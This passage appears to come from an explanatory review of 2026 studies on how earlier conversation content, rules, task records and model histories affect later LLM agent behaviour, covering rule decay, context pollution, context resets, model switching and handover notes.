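In Gamage (2026), *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, how well a model keeps following a rule depends on whether the rule requires or prohibits something. The experiment simulates a session in which a model investigates a fault in a web application. At turn 2, the model reads a file with eight formatting rules. Three are requirements, such as including the incident number INC-08453 in every response, and five are prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. At a turn between 5 and 25, the user asks for a detailed incident report, and a program checks which rules the report follows.

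Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16. It included the incident number every time. Three of the four models with results for individual rules showed a similar difference between rules. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, hardly broke any rules.

Arithmetic may explain part of the difference. The incident number has to appear only once, but the ban on bullet points has to hold at every place where a list would be natural. Suppose a report has 20 such places. If the chance of a bullet point at each one is 1.6%, about 73% of reports will have none. If the chance rises to 5.4%, only about 33% will. A small increase in the model's tendency to use bullet points can therefore make it look as if the model has stopped following the rule. The model can also copy required phrases from its earlier replies.

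Gamage attributes the decline to attention dilution but didn't measure attention. Failures increased with the number of tokens in the context, while the number of turns had no detectable effect of its own. In some runs, 20 descriptions of cloud tools added roughly 10,000 tokens. Gamage also tested two models with neutral descriptions of similar length and concluded that the content of the cloud descriptions caused 62% to 100% of the additional failures. But neither model was among the four with results for individual rules, so this doesn't explain why prohibitions fared worse. Repeating the rules before compliance became unreliable restored compliance.

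Users of coding tools also report that rules disappear. One developer had told a model to store currency as integers, and the rule was gone after the model regenerated the code. Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, collected accounts like this one and then tested whether an unrelated request in between is enough to cause the loss. Each trial had four turns:

1. The user asks for a shopping-cart module.
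2. The user tells the model to store all amounts of money as whole minor units, such as cents.
3. The user asks for a method that returns the three most expensive items, which has nothing to do with the rule.
4. The user asks for the complete module.

Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 kept the rule in all 15 trials that Sato could judge, and in all eight judgeable trials of a version in which the third turn asked them to restructure the module. This rules out a very high rate of loss in such short sessions, but not a moderate one. A model that lost the rule 10% of the time would have about a one in five chance of passing 15 trials without a loss. The modules were only about 40 to 100 lines long, and the rule was visible in code that already stored money as integers.

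### Which content lasts ten turns

Whether old content keeps affecting answers also depends on what kind of content it is. Wang (2026) ran a small test of this in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, injecting four kinds of content into conversations with Llama 3.1 8B and checking whether they still affected its answers after ten turns on other topics.

| Injected content | Affected answers at the start | After ten turns |
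|---|---|---|
| A preference, such as always recommending Python | 100% | 100% |
| An instruction, such as including a certain phrase | 100% | 100% |
| A style of signing off | 90% | 10% |
| A false fact, such as Lyon being the capital of France | 0% | 0% |

The model rejected the false facts from the beginning, presumably because it had learned the correct ones in training, but two Qwen coding models kept repeating false facts in a longer version of the test. Each figure in the table comes from only ten runs per scenario, so even 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

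The sign-off result seems to conflict with Gamage's, where models reliably ended their replies with a required phrase. Whether a rule requires or prohibits something can't be the only factor. The two tests used different models and wording, so it is unclear why the results differ.

Nobody revoked the injected content, so its persistence isn't necessarily an error. A user may want a preference for Python to last ten turns. The preference becomes a problem when the next task calls for another language and the user doesn't think to mention it.

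### How strongly a record should bind the model

Software can help with both kinds of error by keeping an explicit record of which rules and steps are active. Zhu and Yuan found that a record improved compliance while the rule was valid. The record, combined with an automatic check of each answer and up to two retries, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate at turn 12 from 54.0% to 78.4%. But their revocation test shows that an outdated record can be harmful, and a model can also ignore a correct one.

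Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, varied how much control a record of task state has over an agent. In each episode, the agent works through a purchasing project over 44 turns. The user requests steps out of order, cancels one midway, and sometimes mentions a finished step without asking the agent to repeat it. An episode counts as a success only if the agent carries out every due step once, repeats a step only on request, and leaves cancelled and blocked steps alone.

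The agent received information about the state of the project in one of four ways:

- only the conversation
- an accurate checklist at every turn
- a directive at every turn, for example that the requested step is already done or cancelled
- the same directive, plus software that refuses any action that conflicts with the recorded state.

| Successful episodes with 10 steps (%) | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
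|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 25 | 38 | 80 |
| Checklist | 32 | 55 | 80 |
| Directives | 68 | 84 | 88 |
| Enforcement | 98 | 98 | 95 |

The low figures in the first row are partly due to the strict scoring. An agent that handled 98% of turns correctly, with independent errors, would complete only 41% of the episodes without a mistake. Reasoning at every turn greatly improved the results for the conversation alone and narrowed the gaps between the methods.

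Without reasoning, the agent often made errors even with an accurate checklist. In one episode, the user mentioned a finished step again with a new order number. The agent noted that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then carried it out a second time. Qwen3-235B's success rate with the conversation alone fell from 38% to 27% when the project plan didn't say that each step should happen only once. Here too, the user had left the scope of an instruction unstated, and the agent treated a new mention of an old step as a request to repeat it.

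A record worked much better in Zhu and Yuan's test, where an outdated one was enough to bring back a revoked rule, because it contained a rule for the model to follow. A checklist gives only the status of each step, so the agent has to work out what to do. Who writes the record also seems to matter. Qwen3-235B succeeded in 70% of episodes when it kept its own unchecked list, compared with 55% when it received the accurate checklist.

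Mistakes in a record can do more harm when the record has more control. When Zhang and colleagues introduced errors into the enforced state, the success rate fell from 98% to 72% with an average of about 0.8 errors per episode, and to 6% with 6.5 errors. They also reworded the users' requests, so the software sometimes matched them to the wrong step. This reduced success from 92% to 58% with directives and from 100% to 78% with enforcement, but had no significant effect on agents that had only the conversation or the checklist.

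Enforcement also did worse on PM-Bench, a benchmark in which the agent has to recognise from ordinary text when an action is due. There, just showing the agent the record worked at least as well as directives or enforcement. For the smaller model, enforcing the software's judgement was worse than giving the agent no record.

An unannounced change of task is closer to PM-Bench than to the purchasing project. Software can enforce a cancelled step because its status is definite, but deciding whether a British date rule applies to a US sales file requires judging what the user meant. If the software wrongly enforced the old rule, it would reject a correct cleaning script.

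## When earlier work helps or harms the next task

Besides rules and facts, an old session contains the model's trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of its messages, actions, tool results and, where the software keeps it, reasoning. For the reporting script, the trajectory includes the model's interpretation of "monthly report", a first version that failed, the repair, and a working example of how to process a sales file. A list of facts could record that the report is finished and which folder it is in, but the trajectory also shows how the model worked. Because the model continues text, it may keep working the same way.

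### When a model's own replies lower its accuracy

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) states the harmful case as an inequality. Let $U_t$ be the user's messages up to the current one and $A_{t-1}$ the model's replies before it. The replies do harm, on average, if

$$P(\text{correct}\mid U_t,A_{t-1})<P(\text{correct}\mid U_t)$$

A model would satisfy the inequality if it answered 70% of requests correctly with its earlier replies in the context and 80% without them. The inequality doesn't hold for every request. The paper calls a request self-contained if the user's messages alone provide enough information to answer it, and referential if the answer depends on something that only the model's replies contain. "Rename the second function" is referential because the model can't do it without seeing its earlier code.

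Most evidence for the inequality comes from tasks that users explain bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower than with the complete instructions. GPT-4.1's score fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on programming problems and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions explains little of the loss.

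Much of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and found that the best runs were only moderately worse than the best runs with complete instructions, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. They observed that models often answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those early answers. For example, if a user asks for monthly totals and mentions two turns later that the company's months end on the 25th, a model that has already written code for calendar months may patch that code instead of regrouping the rows.

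The comparison with complete instructions changes both the number of turns and the replies, so it can't show how much harm the replies do. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* isolates their effect by replacing every earlier reply in finished conversations of the same kind with "Acknowledged" and having the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations with five models, this raised the average score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 when "Acknowledged" was repeated to match the length of the original reply, so the gain came from removing the replies' content and hardly depended on their length.

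The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with complete instructions. Most replacements left the final score unchanged, but in 64% of the conversations, replacing at least one of the replies raised it. This figure probably overstates the harm, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and some scores might have changed in a rerun even without an edit.

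Huang and colleagues tested models on real conversations and used GPT-5 to judge the responses. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better responses than keeping the full replies. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality modestly. In that test, however, the earlier replies came from the chatbot in the original conversation. When the earlier replies were the models' own, leaving them out often worked about as well as keeping them.

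In the same study, Huang and colleagues used another model to check 729 GPT-5.2 responses for context pollution, and it flagged 14.3% of them. In the most common type, with 39 cases, the response kept to the direction of an earlier reply although the user had asked for something else. The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated 96 flagged responses from the three most common types. None of the new responses showed the pollution. Context length alone therefore doesn't explain these cases, but part of the result was guaranteed, since a response can't copy faulty code from a reply that has been removed.

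### One task in pieces, or two tasks in a row

An early misreading of one task differs from carry-over between two tasks. In the tests with split instructions, every user message stays relevant to the end, and together the messages fully specify the task, so removing the model's replies can't remove anything needed to complete it.

In the running example, the user's messages are part of the problem. Deleting the model's replies would remove the day-first code, the grouping and the totals, but "dates as DD/MM/YYYY" would remain because the user typed it. Checking the old replies for errors may not reveal anything to remove either, since the code that groups British sales by month was right for the reporting task.

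Real conversations are a closer match because users change the subject in them, as in the example where UMAP settings reappeared in t-SNE code. But Huang and colleagues didn't separate changes of subject from corrections within one task when they counted polluted responses, so their count can't be used as a rate of carry-over between tasks.

### Rebuilding the request from the user's messages

Instead of deleting all replies, software can try to work out which parts of the conversation still hold. *Agentic Context Management* proposes a system called AC3, which puts a second language model, the analyser, between the conversation and the assistant. In the version called Reset, it works as follows:

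1. The analyser reads only the user's and system's messages and writes one consolidated description of the task.
2. It then compares the assistant's replies with that description and lists what was right and what was wrong.
3. If it finds a substantial problem, the software replaces the conversation with the description, the work the analyser judged correct, and the user's latest message.

On 107 database problems with split instructions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 56.1% with the full history, 69.2% with its own replies removed, and 75.7% with Reset. On 100 programming problems, Reset raised the score from 83.0% to 92.0%. The paper reports larger gains on problems chosen for their difficulty, but some of those gains may come only from that selection. In one set of mathematics tests, 47% of the analyser's outputs already contained the answer, so the analyser may have solved those problems itself.

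Hiding the replies in the first step was essential. In a version that adds the analysis to the conversation without deleting anything, showing the analyser the replies while it wrote the description cut accuracy from 80% to 40% in mathematics and from 53% to 11% in programming. These are single runs on small sets of hard problems. Telling the analyser to rely only on what the user had said didn't close the gap. So a model that reviews an old session can pick up the same misreading it is supposed to find.

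In tool use, by contrast, keeping the full history works better than omitting the model's own earlier messages. On a benchmark in which an agent solves customers' phone problems, three models completed 68% to 79% of tasks with the full history and 0% without their earlier messages. The results of their diagnostic checks existed only in those messages, so the agents repeated the checks until they ran out of steps. The most cautious version of AC3 scored 58% to 72%, which was lower than the full history for every model, although the differences weren't statistically significant.

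*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* also tested AC3 on real chats. A GPT-5-mini judge preferred AC3's responses to those produced with the full history or without the replies. That preference is fragile, because in another check three other judges preferred leaving the replies out over using Reset.

The first step of AC3 has a weakness when the task changes. A description drawn from all of the user's messages could combine the British date rule with the request to clean the US file. To avoid this, the analyser would first have to recognise that the messages describe two tasks.

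### Continuing another model's work

Products switch models during a session, for example to save money. Two studies have used such switches to test what a history passes on besides facts. If it passed on only facts, it would matter little which model had written it, as long as the facts were the same.

In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write every reply except the last, which a second model wrote. They compared the result with conversations in which the second model wrote every reply. Nine models gave 72 combinations on each of two benchmarks.

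On Multi-IF, where each of three turns adds requirements such as a word limit, 18 combinations differed significantly from the baseline, against about four expected by chance, and 16 of the 18 were improvements. GPT-5-nano did best after Claude Sonnet 4.5, gaining 13 percentage points. The largest loss was nearly 8 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 after GPT-5-nano. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher after every other model's replies than after its own, so a model doesn't necessarily do best when continuing from its own replies. However, Khraishi and colleagues note that the score also reflects how well the first model met the earlier requirements, so part of the gain may come from the scoring.

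The other benchmark, CoQA, consists of a series of questions about a passage that stays in the context. DeepSeek-V3.2 still lost 4.5 points on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer when GPT-5-nano had answered the earlier questions. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the second model sometimes stays consistent with earlier answers instead of checking the passage again.

*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied switches between separate tasks. Agents shopped, planned trips and searched the web over several sessions, and later tasks depended on earlier results. In one shopping example, Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, typed short search queries and bought the wrong item after its own earlier sessions. After sessions by the larger Qwen3.5-27B, the small model typed more detailed queries and bought the right item. Both histories recorded the same correct purchases,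 so the difference lay in how the models had made those purchases.

To measure such changes, Choi and colleagues defined a normalised shift. Let $v_Y$ be the average of some behaviour when model $Y$ continues from its own history, $v_X$ the average for model $X$ with its own history, and $v_{X\to Y}$ the average when $Y$ continues from $X$'s history:

$$\pi_{X\to Y}=\frac{v_{X\to Y}-v_Y}{v_X-v_Y}$$

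A shift of zero means $Y$ behaves as usual, and a shift of one means it behaves like $X$. If the small model normally used 4 words per query and the large model 10, but the small model used 8.5 after inheriting the large model's history, the shift would be 0.75.

Search wording, tool use and checking habits all shifted towards those of the model that had written the history. With the small model's shopping sessions in its context, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the budget less often and checked its work less often, almost down to the small model's level. The small model did both more often with the large model's sessions in its context. In travel planning, references to the required output format and to earlier sessions shifted in the same way. The shifts were weaker in web search, where long documents filled the history and the software sometimes had to compress it.

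Inheriting a stronger model's history generally improved results, and inheriting a weaker one's generally worsened them. The pattern remained when Choi and colleagues compared only histories with the same successes and failures. This doesn't prove that the habits caused the difference, because such histories can still contain different information.

They also tried removing the reasoning from the history or summarising each session before the switch. The table shows the percentage of remaining tasks that the second model completed, averaged over the three kinds of task.

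| Switch | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

Both edits reduced the transfer of habits, but that helped only when the habits came from the weaker model. The small model's results fell by roughly half without the stronger model's full record. That record may have provided an example of how to work, or useful information in the reasoning, such as intermediate results. Based on this pattern, Choi and colleagues devised a rule for repeated switches: summarise only the weaker model's sessions, and only when a stronger model takes over. This beat passing on the full history in all 16 combinations of models, tasks and starting order, by 0.6 to 18.6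 points.

This is closer to the running example than the tests with split instructions are, because the habits carried over from one task to the next. If the model had compared row counts before and after each step of the reporting script, keeping that session in context could lead it to check the cleaned file too. The same carryover could also lead it to add the unnecessary grouping and totals.

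### One continuing session or a fresh one

In *NavHarness*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared continued and fresh sessions. Claude Opus 5 controlled a simulated robot that had to find one object after another in a house, with 2,669 search tasks in all. In one condition, a single conversation continued across tasks. In another, each task began with a fresh conversation and no record of earlier tasks, although the robot stayed where it was. The full NavHarness system also starts each task with a fresh conversation, but it keeps maps, task records and notes in files that the model can open.

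| Arrangement | Tasks completed (%) | Path efficiency (SPL) |
|---|---|---|
| One continuing session | 54.9 | 32.8 |
| Fresh session for each task | 58.9 | 34.9 |
| NavHarness without memory of earlier tasks | 66.8 | 37.4 |
| Full NavHarness | 81.5 | 55.0 |

SPL gives less credit for a success if the robot took a detour. The robot did slightly worse in the continuing session than in a fresh one, even though the continuing session contained more information about the house. Zhao and colleagues suggest that old goals and observations competed with information relevant to the current task.

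Memory across tasks accounts for 14.7 of the 22.6 points between fresh sessions and the full system. NavHarness also gives the model a map within each task, restarts failing searches, and checks whether a task is complete. The third row keeps these features and removes only what earlier tasks left behind. Memory also reduced movement, as the robot took 25% more steps without earlier task records and 32% more without the earlier map.

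A robot in the same house can nearly always use what it learned there before, but a cleaning script may need little from a reporting script. In the running example, stored memory could therefore help much less than for the robot, and starting fresh could help more.

NavHarness also restarts the conversation within a task when a search goes badly. The old session first writes a note for the new one, and Zhao and colleagues varied this note:

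| What the new session received | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| No restart | 71.1 |
| Restart with an empty note | 72.9 |
| Restart with a note from another task | 68.5 |
| Restart with an ordinary summary of the same length | 73.2 |
| Restart with the structured note | 81.5 |

Neither restarting alone nor an ordinary summary helped much. The structured note lists the places the robot searched, the places it ruled out (with the observation behind each exclusion), a reliable landmark, untried options, and remaining uncertainties. The distinction between "searched" and "ruled out" matters because a robot can visit a room without seeing every corner of it. A note from the wrong task was worse than an empty one, even in a new conversation.

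### What condensing loses

Condensing keeps a session going but replaces its older part with something shorter. Lu, McAuley and Zhang (2026), in *Pack Light, CarryOn*, tested this on long computer tasks such as editing a presentation, using Claude Opus 4.7. Their system, CarryOn, keeps three things:

- references to finished work, such as files and findings, with the conditions for reusing them
- the "execution context", which contains current goals, constraints and unfinished work
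- the most recent actions in full.

The idea is that a saved presentation already contains the result of the edits, so the model doesn't need the history of making them. On the whole benchmark, CarryOn cut the average cost per task from $36.83 to $23.62, including the cost of managing the context, and raised the partial-credit score from 43.9% to 49.7%. It saved money only in longer runs, because condensing the context also costs money.

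On 40 of these tasks, Lu and colleagues compared several ways of condensing and removed parts of CarryOn:

| Context | Tasks fully completed | Score with partial credit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra condensing | 9 (22.5%) | 50.3 |
| Recent messages only | 6 (15.0%) | 37.4 |
| Ordinary summary | 6 (15.0%) | 44.9 |
| CarryOn | 9 (22.5%) | 55.9 |
| CarryOn without execution context | 7 (17.5%) | 44.0 |
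| CarryOn without references to finished work | 10 (25.0%) | 44.6 |

Removing the execution context cut full completion from 22.5% to 17.5%, a difference of only two tasks that could easily be chance. Removing the references added one completed task. The partial-credit score is better evidence that both parts matter, because it fell by more than 11 points when either was removed. The agent also cost 22% more to run without the references, since it had to recover or repeat earlier results.

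Keeping only recent messages did worst on the partial-credit score, although keeping the latest six stories had worked in Coleman and colleagues' much simpler test. A constraint given at the start of a long task can still apply at the end, and dropping messages by age removes it.

The ordinary summary did badly here, while Huang and colleagues' one-sentence summaries did well. Their method shortened only the model's replies and left the user's messages intact, so it couldn't lose a constraint the user stated. They also tested it on chats, which depend less on the exact state of files and programs.

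A summary can also be too faithful if it preserves earlier mistakes. In the AC3 experiments, a model told to compress the conversation without losing content scored between 47.7% and 53.3% on the database problems, compared with 56.1% for the full history. None of its 340 summaries mentioned an error, so they repeated the assistant's misreadings.

### A handover note for the cleaning script

When the reporting job is done, the user could open a fresh session and give it a short handover note, so that the library rule isn't lost with everything else. A useful note could contain the following:

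- The user asked for "standard library only" when requesting the reporting script and gave no reason.
- The user asked for dates as DD/MM/YYYY in the monthly report on the British file. No date format has been agreed for any other file.
- The finished script and report are in the project folder, and the script ran without errors on the British file.
- The first version failed because of the way this computer saves text files, and the final script contains the fix. (This cause is invented for the example.)
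- It is unknown whether the cleaned US file will feed into the monthly report.

The first two items keep the user's words and the task they belonged to. The first item could be shortened to "The user can't install add-ons", but that is a guess, and it would read as a fact in the next session. The item about the failed version keeps the cause because the cleaning script will run on the same computer. The code can stay in its file so that the new session doesn't start with an example of grouping and totals. If that example is worth following, for instance because it checks its output carefully, the note can name the file and the part to copy.

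Suppose the note contains only "Dates: DD/MM/YYYY". The new window has no old code, error messages or earlier replies, but the model would probably still read the US dates day-first. Without the request for a British report beside it, the rule looks like a current instruction, much like the outdated record that brought back revoked rules in Zhu and Yuan's test.

Checking the note before using it helps but doesn't remove the problem. In NavHarness, a separate model checks whether each task was completed. With this check, 90.7% of the stored outcomes were correct, compared with 82.6% when the system accepted every claim. Zhao and colleagues warn that an error that passes the check can spread into the notes about the house, and that correcting one record doesn't correct its copies.

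Keeping the old session on disk and putting its location in the note is therefore useful. In one NavHarness search, an incomplete house note led the robot to the wrong mirror. After a restart, the model searched the older task records and found a detail missing from the summary, that an earlier attempt had not checked a wall behind an open door.
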